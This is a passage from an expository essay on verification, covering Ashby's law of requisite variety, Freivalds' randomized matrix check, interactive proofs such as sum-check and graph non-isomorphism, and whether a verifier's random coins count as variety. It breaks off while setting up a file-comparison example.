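Even a perfect verifier only judges the answers that the prover puts forward. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) proposes a similar division of labour for a machine that could solve problems too hard for its designer. He treats problem solving as selection. He argues that producing possible answers is easy, since a random process will eventually produce all of them, and that the hard part is picking out the right one.

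Ashby describes this as an exchange between two agents. One goes through the candidates while the other sends the signals "reject, reject, …, accept". Suppose exactly one of 1,024 candidates is right, so finding it takes 10 bits of selection. If the candidates arrive in random order, the second agent sends about 512 verdicts on average. Ashby notes that this is inefficient because the two signals are far from equally likely. The first verdict is "reject" in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so on average it carries only about a hundredth of a bit.

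A verdict carries a full bit when both answers are equally likely. The second agent could instead say whether the right candidate is among a given 512, then whether it is among a given half of those that remain, and so on. Ten answers would be enough. In his book on cybernetics, Ashby applies this method to finding one particular atom in the visible universe, which he takes to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. At one question a second, the search would take just over four minutes. Testing the atoms individually, at a million a second, would take a number of centuries too long to write across the page. Two responses can be enough to select from an enormous set if the regulator can use them repeatedly and someone can ask about whole groups.

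A prover can also shorten the search by proposing the right candidate first. The verifier accepts it, and one verdict completes a selection that would otherwise have taken answers to ten well-chosen questions or several hundred poorly chosen ones. That verdict supplies at most one of the ten bits the selection requires, so the prover must have supplied at least the other nine, unless it made a lucky guess.

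Ashby's rule is that a whole selection, measured in bits, cannot exceed the sum of its parts. For example, a 2-bit selection followed by a 3-bit selection gives at most 5 bits, which is not enough to single out one card from a pack of 52, because that takes 5.7 bits. The parts may come from different people, which Ashby calls supplementation. A husband might decide that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leave the rest of the choice to his wife.

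In Ashby's paper on the amplifier, a man who knows of two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to telephone Green, which is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The man's small choice leads to a much larger one, but only because the secretary does most of the selecting. In the book, Ashby compares the basic type of amplifier to a boy who can lift heavy weights because his father is willing to lift them for him.

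Ashby had already built something close to the verifier's veto in his Homeostat, a machine with four needles that had to stay steady at their central positions. When they did not, one part of the machine changed the connections in the rest, drawing on about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. When the needles settled, that part stopped making changes. It could only keep or change a combination, and in this way it selected arrangements that Ashby had not worked out in advance. Ashby described each part of such a system as having a power of veto over the resting states of the other.

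A dishonest prover, unlike a table of random numbers, may search for false claims that the verifier fails to catch. The verifier's veto also cannot make a prover offer anything useful. If every candidate is wrong, a perfect verifier will reject them all and finish without an answer.

The number of verdicts also doesn't show how hard it is to choose between them. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares the work of solving various problems with that of checking the solutions. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet takes moments to propose but years to test. Preparation can sometimes make checking easier, as when an examiner has an answer key or a programmer has good test cases. "Accept" and "reject" are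 enough in all these examples, but without such preparation the verifier of the diet would need years to choose between them.

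## How random challenges help a verifier that cannot compute the answer

A verifier needs some way to choose between accepting and rejecting a claim, and random questions provide one. The verifier can pick questions that are easy to ask and to check, but that a prover who has made a false claim is likely to get wrong.

### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B means computing n² entries, each by multiplying a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adding the n results. That takes n³ multiplications, or a billion for n = 1,000. Faster methods exist, but they are complicated, and no known method takes as few as n² steps.

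Suppose a prover supplies a matrix C and claims that AB = C. In the late 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check this without computing AB. Rao (2023), in *Lecture 13*, gives it in this form:

1. The verifier tosses n coins to get a column r of zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. It multiplies C by r.
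4. It accepts if A(Br) = Cr and rejects otherwise.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, and the check does this three times. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

If C is correct, the two columns are always equal and the verifier accepts. If C is wrong, the error matrix D = C − AB has a nonzero entry e in some row i and column j. The verifier accepts only if every row of Dr is zero. Row i of Dr is e × rⱼ plus an amount set by the other coins. Whatever those coins show, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes row i by e, so at most one of the two values can make the row zero. The verifier therefore rejects a wrong C with probability at least one half.

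A small case shows both results. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A dishonest prover claims (20, 21) and (43, 50) instead, so the error matrix has 1, −1 in its first row and 0, 0 in its second. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
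| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (20, 43) | reject |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (21, 50) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | accept |

A verifier that picks r at random catches this prover half the time. But a prover who knows in advance that r will be (1, 1) can always avoid detection by adding 1 to one entry and subtracting 1 from its neighbour in the same row, because the two changes cancel.

Every fixed r has a blind spot, the set of false claims it accepts. The blind spot of (1, 1) contains every matrix whose errors cancel within each row, and the blind spot of (1, 0) contains every matrix whose errors are all in the second column. A fixed r may still be good at catching accidents, as (1, 1) catches any mistake in a single entry, but a prover who knows r can design an error that passes the check. Choosing r at random helps because each false claim lies in at most half of the blind spots, and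 the prover cannot predict which r the verifier will use.

Twenty checks, each with new coin flips, leave an error of at most 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million, and take 60 million multiplications, or 6% of a billion. Raskhodnikova (2022) notes in *Randomness in Computing* that the fastest known way to check the product without coin flips is to do the multiplication.

A wider range of random values works even better. Suppose the verifier does all its arithmetic modulo a prime q, keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. It picks a random number s from the q possible remainders and sets r = (1, s, s², …, sⁿ⁻¹). Each entry of Dr is then a polynomial in s of degree at most n − 1, which equals zero for at most n − 1 values of s unless it is zero everywhere. With n = 1,000 and q = 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance of error is at most 999/q, or about 4 in 10¹⁶, provided the matrix entries are small enough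 that taking remainders loses nothing. One such check uses about 61 coin flips and is far more reliable than twenty of the original checks, which use 20,000.

With Freivalds' check, the verifier learns whether C is right without learning what the right product is. It could have computed that product itself in a billion steps, so the check only saves time.

### A coin the prover must not see

A graph is a set of numbered points with lines joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the renumbering. To show that they are not, it would have to rule out every renumbering, of which there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for graphs with 20 points. Arora and Barak use graph non-isomorphism as an example of a problem that has an interactive proof but no known short certificate.

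Suppose the prover claims that graphs G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic. The verifier can test the claim as follows:

1. It tosses a coin to choose G₁ or G₂.
2. It renumbers the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the graph that it thinks H came from.
4. The verifier accepts if the reply is right and rejects if it is wrong.

Two graphs, G₁ and G₂, have four points each. In G₁ the lines form the path 1–2–3–4, and in G₂ they form a star, with point 1 joined to each of the others. Renumbering a star always gives a star, so the prover can always tell which graph H came from. If G₂ is instead the path 2–4–1–3, the claim is false. There are twelve ways to number a path of four points, and a random renumbering of either graph is equally likely to produce any of them. H then contains no information about the coin, so the prover can only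 guess, like the overseer whose log looks the same whether or not there was a breach. The prover's chance of guessing correctly in twenty rounds in a row is 2⁻²⁰.

The verifier must hide both the coin flip and the renumbering until the prover has answered, because a prover who knew the renumbering could undo it and see which graph the verifier had started with. The verifier can safely reveal both afterwards. *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of notes on interactive proofs, credits Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson with discovering a proof of this kind for graph non-isomorphism in 1987.

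Like Arthur in the taste test, the verifier only has to compare the reply with its own coin flip, while the prover has the difficult task of recognizing H. The prover can do this if the claim is true, but no prover, however powerful, can do it if the claim is false.

The prover can also be an untrusted computer program. Arora and Barak describe Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's proposal to check a program's individual answers, because no general method can decide whether a program is correct on all inputs. If a program reports that two graphs are not isomorphic, the checker picks one at random, randomly renumbers its vertices, and asks the same program to compare the result with both originals. A program that was wrong about the pair passes k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Passing supports only that one answer, since the program may still be wrong about other graphs.

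### What a verifier without coins can check

A verifier that makes no random choices gains nothing from asking questions, because the prover can predict them. A prover who knows the verifier's procedure can work through the whole exchange alone and send it as a single document. The verifier then checks that each question is the one it would have asked and that it would have accepted at the end. No such document exists for a false claim, because a prover could otherwise use the replies in it to fool the verifier in a live exchange.

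The document is a certificate. The class NP consists of the problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time, the usual limit on its number of steps. A completed sudoku grid is one such certificate. Every problem in NP also has a trivial interactive proof, in which the prover sends the certificate and the verifier checks it. Arora and Barak conclude that verifiers that toss no coins can check exactly the problems in NP.

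The same limit applies to a verifier that tosses coins but must never accept a false claim. The prover can write down an exchange with coin results that lead the verifier to accept. Because the verifier never accepts a false claim, this exchange proves the claim is true, so it is again a certificate. To go beyond NP, a verifier must tolerate some chance of accepting a false claim, though it can make that chance extremely small. Arora and Barak note that requiring the verifier to accept true claims every time does not reduce what it can check.

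Random coins do not seem to expand what a verifier can check either, if it asks the prover no questions. In Freivalds' check, for example, the prover only sends the matrix C. Complexity theorists widely believe that one-message proofs of this type cover no more than NP, although coins may make the checking faster. To go beyond NP, the verifier apparently needs to ask unpredictable questions that the prover has to answer.

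### Adding up a billion terms

The sum-check protocol combines the two to test a claim about the value of a very long sum. Let g be a polynomial in n variables, with degree at most d in each, and let all arithmetic be modulo a prime q. The prover claims that the values of g at every combination of zeros and ones add up to K. With 30 variables there are 2³⁰ combinations, a little over a billion.

Sums like this can represent questions in logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). A logical formula becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum counts the combinations that make the formula true. The claim that no combination makes it true becomes the claim that K = 0, and nobody knows a short certificate for that claim in general.

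The protocol deals with one variable at a time:

1. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(X) with at most d + 1 coefficients. It claims that this is what the sum becomes when the first variable stays open and the others run through zeros and ones.
2. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = K, and rejects if it does not.
3. The verifier picks a random number a₁ from the q possible values and sends it to the prover.
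4. The prover now has to defend the claim that s₁(a₁) is the sum of g(a₁, x₂, …, xₙ) over the remaining variables. They repeat the same steps for the second variable, then the third, and so on.
5. After n rounds every variable has a random value. The verifier computes g(a₁, …, aₙ) for itself and accepts if it equals the last polynomial's value at aₙ.

For the formula "x or y" with q = 101, the polynomial is g(x, y) = x + y − xy. The true sum is 3, because three of the four combinations satisfy the formula. A dishonest prover claims it is 4. The honest polynomial for the first round is X + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so the prover sends 2X + 1 instead. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4, so it passes the first test.

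The verifier picks a₁ = 10. The prover's polynomial gives 21 there, while the true value is 11, so the prover now has to defend another false claim, that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 21. The honest polynomial, 10 − 9Y, would not give that sum, so the prover sends 10 + Y instead. The verifier then picks a₂ = 7 and gets 17 from the prover's polynomial. It rejects because g(10, 7) is 10 + 7 − 70 = −53, which is 48 modulo 101.

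The protocol works so well because the verifier can set x to values like 10, which stand for neither true nor false. A false total may come from a single wrong term among a billion, and a verifier that sampled terms at random would almost certainly miss it. But two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d values, so if the prover sends the wrong polynomial, it differs from the correct one at almost all of the q values from which the verifier chooses.

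If the current claim is false, the correct polynomial fails the addition test, so the prover must send a different one. The two polynomials agree at no more than d of the q possible values. Unless the verifier happens to pick one of those values, the next claim is false too. If the verifier picks none of them in any of the n rounds, the last claim is false, and the verifier discovers this when it computes g for itself. The probability that it accepts a false claim is therefore at most nd/q.

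For the example with q = 101, this bound is 2 × 1/101, or about 2%. With n = 30, d = 3 and q = 2⁶¹ − 1, it is 90/q, or about one in 26 quadrillion. For a formula made of clauses joined by "and", d = 3 is enough if no variable appears in more than three clauses. The prover sends 30 polynomials with four coefficients each, or 120 numbers in all. The verifier sends up to 30 challenges of about 61 bits each, or about 1,830 random bits, and then returns a one-bit verdict. It evaluates g once, while the prover has to sum about a billion terms. Whether the random bits count as variety in Ashby's sense is a separate question.

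The coins in this protocol are public, but each challenge must still come after the prover's polynomial. If the prover in the example had known that a₁ would be 10, it could have sent 60 + 86X. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, as the false claim requires, and its value at 10 is 11, the true value. The prover could then have answered every remaining question honestly, and the verifier would have accepted a false total.

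Sum-check also relies on exact arithmetic, but computers do most numerical work in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues develop a version for claims that a sum is approximately K, in which each test allows a small error. The chance of accepting a false claim then depends on the size of that allowance relative to the error in the claim, so the guarantee is strongest against large errors.

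### From long sums to PSPACE

The method behind sum-check came as a surprise. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, recall that theorists had generally believed interactive proofs could do little more than NP. Theorists did not expect such proofs for the hardest claims that something does not exist, such as the claim that a graph's points cannot be coloured with three colours so that joined points always differ.

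Lund and colleagues began with a protocol for checking the permanent of a matrix, rather than with logical formulas. The permanent is a sum of products, each using one entry from every row and column. If the matrix records which of N boys and N girls are willing to be partners, its permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone off. The verifier asks for the permanents of several smaller matrices and checks that they add up correctly. It then has several claims to test instead of one, so it merges them two at a time.

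To merge claims about the permanents of matrices C and D, the verifier considers the matrices C + x(D − C), which run from C at x = 0 to D at x = 1. Their permanent is a polynomial in x. The prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 match the two claims. The verifier then picks a random x, and the polynomial's value there becomes the claim about a single new matrix. If either old claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too. The process ends with a matrix with one entry, which the verifier can check directly. Lund and colleagues show that for an N × N matrix the total probability of error is less than N³/p, where p is a prime larger than N! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N). For a 10 × 10 matrix, that is less than one in 3,600.

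Earlier work had shown that a large family of problems, including claims that no solution exists, reduces to computing permanents. All of these problems therefore have interactive proofs. *Lecture Notes 22* dates this result to 13 December 1989 and the next one to 26 December.

That next result, Shamir's *IP = PSPACE* (1992), extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A typical example is working out which player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A computer can try every line of play in turn, which may take an enormous amount of time, but it only has to store the line it is exploring.

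Problems like this turn into formulas such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z …". "There is" becomes a sum and "for every" becomes a product. Arora and Barak explain that plain sum-check fails here because each product can double the degree of the polynomial. After k products the degree may reach 2ᵏ, which would leave too many coefficients for the prover to send. Shamir kept the degree low by adding extra variables to the formula. Another method uses the fact that x² = x when x is 0 or 1, so the parties can replace high powers of a variable with the variable itself without changing any value that matters to the original claim.

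PSPACE is also the upper limit. For any polynomial-time verifier, a computer with polynomial memory can go through all possible exchanges one after another and work out how often the best prover would succeed. Coins and questions together therefore expand the class of problems the verifier can check from NP to exactly PSPACE. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

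The verifier seems to need many rounds of questions to check problems this hard. Lund and colleagues note that if every problem with an interactive proof had one with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a series of problem classes built on NP, and most theorists believe its levels are different.

The theory also assumes an extremely capable prover. To show that no combination satisfies a formula, the prover in these protocols has to count the satisfying combinations, which appears to be harder than finding out whether any exist. Arora and Barak describe it as an open problem whether a weaker prover would suffice. A modern computer can add up 2³⁰ terms, but no machine could add up 2³⁰⁰ one at a time. The verifier would still be protected against false claims about a sum that large, but it might never receive a proof of a true one.

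### Replacing hidden coins with public ones

The test for graph non-isomorphism works only if the coin is hidden, since a prover who can see it can always answer correctly. But Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, showed that any interactive proof with hidden coins and a polynomial-time verifier has a counterpart with public coins, so graph non-isomorphism can also be proved without secrecy. In Arora and Barak's statement of the theorem, the public version needs at most two more messages.

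The protocol turns the claim into one about the size of a set. It starts with all the graphs that can be made by renumbering G₁ or G₂. If the two are isomorphic, both produce the same graphs; otherwise they produce two separate collections, and the set is larger. Because some renumberings leave a graph unchanged, the protocol counts pairs, each made up of a graph and one such renumbering. A path of four points has 12 numberings and 2 renumberings that leave it unchanged, which makes 24 pairs. A star of four points has 4 numberings and 6 such renumberings, which also makes 24. Two isomorphic graphs with four points therefore give 24 pairs, while a path and a star give 48.

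The prover now has to show that the set has 48 members and not 24. The verifier chooses a random hash function, a rule that assigns each possible pair one of 128 values, and picks one of those values at random as a target. It announces both choices. The prover must then find a pair in the set with the target value and supply the renumbering that proves the pair belongs there.

If there are 24 pairs, they cover at most 24 of the 128 values, so the prover succeeds at most 19% of the time. If there are 48, some may share a value, but for a suitable family of hash functions the prover can still succeed at least 30% of the time. Over 1,000 runs, a false claim leads to at most about 188 expected successes, and a true one can lead to at least about 305. A verifier that accepts when it sees more than 250 successes will rarely be wrong in either case.

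Seeing the verifier's coin tosses does not help a dishonest prover, because the two graphs fixed the size of the set before the verifier tossed any coins. The order matters, as it does in sum-check, because a prover that knew the hash function before choosing the set could look for a set that helped it cheat. Arora and Barak therefore stress that the verifier must choose the function independently of the set.

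Sudan and Glasser (2007), in *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*, explain how the idea extends to other proofs. In a proof with hidden coins, the verifier accepts for many possible coin results if the claim is true and for few if it is false. In the public version, the prover in effect shows that it would probably have passed the hidden test. It names a question the verifier might have asked and an answer the verifier would have accepted. It then uses the set-size protocol to show that many coin results would have led to that question and to acceptance, and uses it again to show that there are many such questions.

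Sum-check also shows that hidden coins are unnecessary when the number of rounds is not important, because it uses public coins and extends to all of PSPACE, which contains everything that can be proved with hidden coins. Goldwasser and Sipser's earlier result keeps the number of rounds almost the same. Both results apply to polynomial-time verifiers, and the situation is different for verifiers with only a fixed number of internal states.

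Hidden coins can still make the honest prover's work much easier. In the original test for graph non-isomorphism, the prover only has to say which graph H came from. In the public-coin version, it has to find a member of the set that matches a random target, and Arora and Barak think this looks harder than telling whether two graphs are isomorphic. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, point out that Goldwasser and Sipser's method increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. This doesn't matter for a prover with unlimited computing power, but a real prover that could pass the hidden-coin test might be unable to complete the public-coin one.

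## Whether random coins count as variety in Ashby's sense

In the larger sum-check example, the verifier uses about 1,830 random bits and returns one of two verdicts. If those bits counted towards its variety as a regulator, it would seem to have far more variety than the two verdicts suggest. The version of the law that only counts moves doesn't determine whether they count. Ashby also proved a version that measures how much the regulator's moves depend on the disturbance, and in that version the role of the random bits is well defined.

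### The law in terms of entropy

The entropy H of something uncertain is the average of log₂(1/p) over its possibilities, weighted by p, the probability of each. Eight equally likely claims have an entropy of 3 bits, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. H(R|D) is the entropy of R when D is already known.

The column condition has a counterpart here. For anyone who knows R's move, the outcome E must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance:

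H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).

This is the only condition in Ashby's proof. The other steps hold for any three uncertain quantities, whatever causes what:

1. The joint uncertainty about D and R is the same in whichever order someone learns them, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
2. By the condition, replacing H(D|R) with H(E|R) cannot make the right-hand side smaller, so H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).
3. Learning R cannot, on average, make E more uncertain. H(E|R) is therefore at most H(E), and H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E).
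4. Subtracting H(R) from both sides gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

*The Law of Requisite Knowledge* credits Aulin with adding the term H(R|D), but it already appears in this proof. Ashby's next section adds K.

Since H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information I(D;R), this is the earlier bound in another form:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

The regulator's variety H(R) is the sum of I(D;R), which depends on the disturbance, and H(R|D), which does not. Only I(D;R) can reduce the variety of the outcomes. Ashby observes that the minimum outcome variety is lowest when H(R|D) is zero, "i.e. when R is a determinate function of D". A regulator that adds n independent coin tosses to its response raises both H(R) and H(R|D) by n bits, and the two increases cancel.

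The first table in Ashby's game, with three rows and three columns, shows this. Suppose D is equally likely to play each row, so that H(D) is 1.58 bits. If R looks up the right column for each row, H(R) is 1.58 bits, H(R|D) is zero, and the outcome is always a. If R picks a column at random, H(R) is still 1.58 bits, but so is H(R|D), and a, b and c are equally likely. R would do just as well by playing α every time, which would make H(R) zero.

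A photographer who picks one of twenty camera settings at random has the 4.3 bits of variety that twenty subjects require, but gets only one good negative in twenty on average. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, describe the law as a necessary but not sufficient condition, and the photographer meets it but still usually fails. Principia Cybernetica Web adds that blind action becomes less likely to work as the variety of disturbances grows.

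One could count the sum-check verifier's 1,830 coins and its verdict as a single response with up to 1,831 bits of variety. The coins are independent of the prover's original claim, so they carry no information about it, and adding the verdict supplies at most one bit. The whole response therefore carries at most one bit of information about the claim, including whether it is true.

Ashby recommends treating noise in the regulated system as part of the disturbance. One could treat the coins the same way, but that doesn't help either. If each of eight claims can occur with four equally likely coin results, the table has 32 rows, or 5 bits. But each verdict is now right in 16 rows instead of 4, so log₂ k rises from 2 bits to 4, and the verdict must still supply 5 − 4 = 1 bit.

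### Coins and the correction channel

The same distinction underlies Ashby's comparison of a regulator to a correction channel, which can remove no more noise than the information it carries. He is referring to Theorem 10 in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). In Ashby's case the message has zero entropy, because a regulator tries to "transmit" a constant. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991, reprinted from 1958), Ashby recalls that he noticed the connection only after finding the law.

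Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits and reverses each one with probability 0.1. The uncertainty about which digits it has reversed is about 469 bits, so the correction channel must carry at least that much. A channel carrying 1,000 random digits would exceed that minimum but correct nothing, because the digits are unrelated to the errors.

Capacity is an upper limit on what a regulator can achieve. One of Ashby's exercises describes a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, a total of about 6.3 bits a second. This is normally enough in practice, so the reader can estimate how much variety gusts, traffic and shoals usually produce. A helmsman who chose rudder positions at random would still send up to 5.6 bits a second to the rudder, but those bits would carry no information about the shoals.

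### A random check on eight claims

Take the eight equally likely claims again, with right and wrong as the outcomes. K is 2 bits, so the bound is

H(E) ≥ 1 − I(D;R).

A coin-toss verdict has I = 0, and a correct one has I = 1.

Many random checks fall between these extremes. Suppose half of all claims are true, and a check always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one with probability one half, which is the worst Freivalds' check can do. The check accepts three quarters of all claims, so its verdict has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The coins account for 0.5 bits of this, because the verdict is as uncertain as a fair coin toss when the claim is false and certain when it is true. The remaining 0.31 bits are information about the claim.

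The bound then leaves at least 0.69 bits of uncertainty, exactly the average uncertainty of a user who sees the verdict but doesn't know the claim. Such a user can be sure that a rejection is right, but one acceptance in three is wrong.

Repeating the check with fresh coins, and accepting only if every run succeeds, changes the figures quickly:

| Number of checks | Chance of accepting a false claim | Information in the verdict (bits) |
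|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.994 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.99999 |

Twenty checks use twenty times as many coins as one, but the final verdict depends on the coins far less. Their contribution to the verdict's entropy falls from 0.5 bits to about 0.00001 bits, so the verdict is almost a determinate function of the claim, as Ashby's bound requires. The information comes from the verifier's calculations on the claim, and the coins only determine which calculations it does.

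A check without coins can score higher on this measure. Suppose all eight claims are equally likely, and a fixed check accepts the four true ones, rejects claims 5 and 6, and wrongly accepts claims 7 and 8. Its verdict depends only on the claim, so all 0.81 bits of its entropy are information about the claim. But the extra half bit, compared with the single random check, only separates some false claims from others, which doesn't help in judging truth. Both checks are wrong a quarter of the time.

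However, a dishonest prover would not choose among the claims at random. If it knows the fixed check, it can make claim 7 every time and always succeed. The random check would reject each false claim, including claim 7, half the time.

### What coins do against an opponent

A defender of the random verifier can base an answer on this. Ashby's regulator sees D's move and can look up the right reply, so it doesn't need coins. A verifier that cannot work out the right reply must rely on a partial check, and every fixed partial check has a blind spot. A prover that knows the check can aim at the blind spot, as if the verifier had moved first.

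The same three-by-three table can represent a verifier that can inspect only one of a claim's three places, exactly one of which contains an error. D's row is the place with the error, R's column is the place the verifier inspects, and the outcome a means that the verifier finds the error, so a appears once in each row and each column. As in Ashby's game, R always wins if it sees the row, can lose every time if D knows its column in advance, and wins one time in three if it picks a column at random, whatever D does.

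More generally, suppose the claim has N places and the verifier can inspect t of them. If it always inspects the same t places, a prover who knows them can put the error somewhere else. If it chooses t places at random, it catches a single error with probability t/N, wherever the prover puts it. With 1,000 places and 20 inspections, that probability is 2%.

No other way of choosing the places gives a better guarantee. Any rule gives each place some probability of inspection, and these probabilities add up to at most t. At least one place therefore has a probability of t/N or less, and a prover who knows the rule can put the error there. The prover can also guarantee, by picking the bad place at random, that no verifier with t inspections catches it with probability higher than t/N.

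The two guarantees are both t/N. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that such guarantees are always equal in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, if both players may choose their moves at random. Game theorists call a random choice a mixed strategy and a fixed choice a pure strategy. With pure strategies alone, the guarantees can be far apart. When t is less than N, the verifier cannot guarantee any chance of catching the error, and the prover cannot guarantee any chance of escape, because each can lose every time to an opponent who knows its choice.

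Ashby knew of this theory, and notes that his outcome table is identical to the "pay-off matrix" on which it is based. But his short account of it treats each player as a determinate system. Chance enters the game only through separate random moves, such as the spin of a roulette wheel or the shuffling of a pack of cards. He does not discuss players who randomize to be unpredictable.

In one of Ashby's exercises, a person looks for a particular card in a shuffled pack of 52. Going through the pack in order takes 26.5 cards on average. Drawing a card at random, then returning it and reshuffling if it is wrong, takes 52 on average, because the person may draw the same wrong card again. Drawing at random without returning cards would take 26.5, the same as going in order, because the shuffle has already put the card in a random place. If an opponent knows that the searcher starts at the top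 and puts the card at the bottom, the orderly search takes all 52 cards, while the random search without returns still averages 26.5. The searcher's random coins, which didn't shorten the search of a shuffled pack, therefore do shorten it against this opponent.

Unpredictability helps little, though, if few of the possible questions reveal the error. A verifier that inspects 20 of 1,000 places at random misses a single bad place 98% of the time. If 500 places are bad, it misses all of them less than once in a million attempts. Freivalds' check resembles the second case, because its algebra ensures that even one wrong entry in the matrix makes the verifier reject for at least half of the possible coin results.

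### Touchette and Lloyd on blind control

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved related limits for control systems in general, first in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) and at greater length in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). The controller's task is to bring a system from an uncertain state to a known one. In open-loop control, such as a hand brake, the action does not depend on the system's state, so the mutual information between state and action is zero. In closed-loop control, the controller measures the state before acting, and the mutual information is positive.

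Their main theorem concerns how much entropy a closed-loop controller can remove from the system. The maximum is the most that any open-loop controller could remove, plus the information that the closed-loop controller gathers. Each bit of information therefore improves on open-loop control by at most one bit. Ashby's bound with repeated outcomes has the same form, since it can also be written as

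H(D) − H(E) ≤ K + I(D;R).

Here K is the most that a fixed response can remove. For the eight claims, K is 2 bits and a correct verdict adds 1, which is enough to remove all 3.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a system that is either 0 or 1 and a controller that can leave it alone or switch it. Suppose both states are equally likely. A controller with a perfect sensor gathers one bit and can make the final state 0 every time. If the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, it supplies about half a bit, and about half a bit of uncertainty remains.

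The other theorem seems to count against coins. Touchette and Lloyd show that in open-loop control, no random mixture of actions removes more entropy than the best single action. The average result of several actions cannot be better than the best of them, and uncertainty about which action the controller took can only add to the uncertainty about the final state. For example, if a two-state system starts at 0 nine times in ten, its entropy is 0.47 bits. Leaving it alone or always switching its state keeps the entropy at 0.47 bits, but tossing a fair coin to decide whether to switch raises it to 1 bit.

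But this theorem applies to one probability distribution of starting states at a time. Some single action is best for each distribution, though it may not be the same action for all of them. If it isn't, an opponent who knows the action can choose a distribution for which another action is better.

Suppose the controller in this example wants the final state to be 0, and an opponent who knows its plan sets the starting state. If the controller always leaves the system alone, the opponent starts it at 1. If the controller always switches it, the opponent starts it at 0. Either way, the final state is always 1, so its entropy is zero even though the controller always fails. If the controller decides by tossing a fair coin instead, the entropy rises to one bit. That is worse by the theorem's measure, but the controller now succeeds half the time. Touchette and Lloyd themselves note that control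 requires more than limiting entropy.

### Which sense of "variety" holds

Random coins add variety in the sense that they increase H(R), but they don't help to satisfy Ashby's bound. Only I(D;R) counts toward the bound, and independent coins add nothing to it. A verifier with two verdicts still has to get its information by examining the claim, however many coins it flips.

The claim is right from the prover's point of view, because variety depends on the observer. To a prover who knows the verifier's procedure, a fixed check is a single possibility that always misses the same errors. Freivalds' check with n coins could be any one of 2ⁿ checks, and an error that passes one of them is caught by at least half of the others. This kind of variety lowers the soundness error, which is the highest probability with which a prover can get a false claim accepted, but Ashby's bound doesn't measure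 that probability.

The coins are independent of the claim, so they give the verifier no information about it, and the prover cannot fit its error to them.

If the coins leak, mutual information can even be misleading. Suppose that in the game with three places the prover learns which place the verifier will inspect, and puts the error at random in one of the other two. The verifier then never finds the error, but I(D;R) rises from zero to 0.58 bits because the prover's move depends on the verifier's. Ashby's inequality still holds, since his proof makes no assumption about which variable influences which. The information can help the verifier only if the verifier's response depends on the prover's move.

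## How much variety a randomised verifier still needs

If coin flips freed a verifier from limits like Ashby's altogether, no counting argument would restrict it. If they only change what has to be counted, a new limit should appear wherever the old one disappears. Comparing two files in different cities is a good test, because simple arithmetic shows how many bits must be sent with and without coin flips.

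### Comparing two distant files

An archive in Lisbon holds a file of n bits, and a contractor, the prover, claims to have stored an exact copy in Oslo. The verifier consists of two computers, one in each city, that the archive owns and trusts. The Lisbon computer sends a message about its file, and the Oslo computer accepts or rejects the copy. The aim is to keep the message short.

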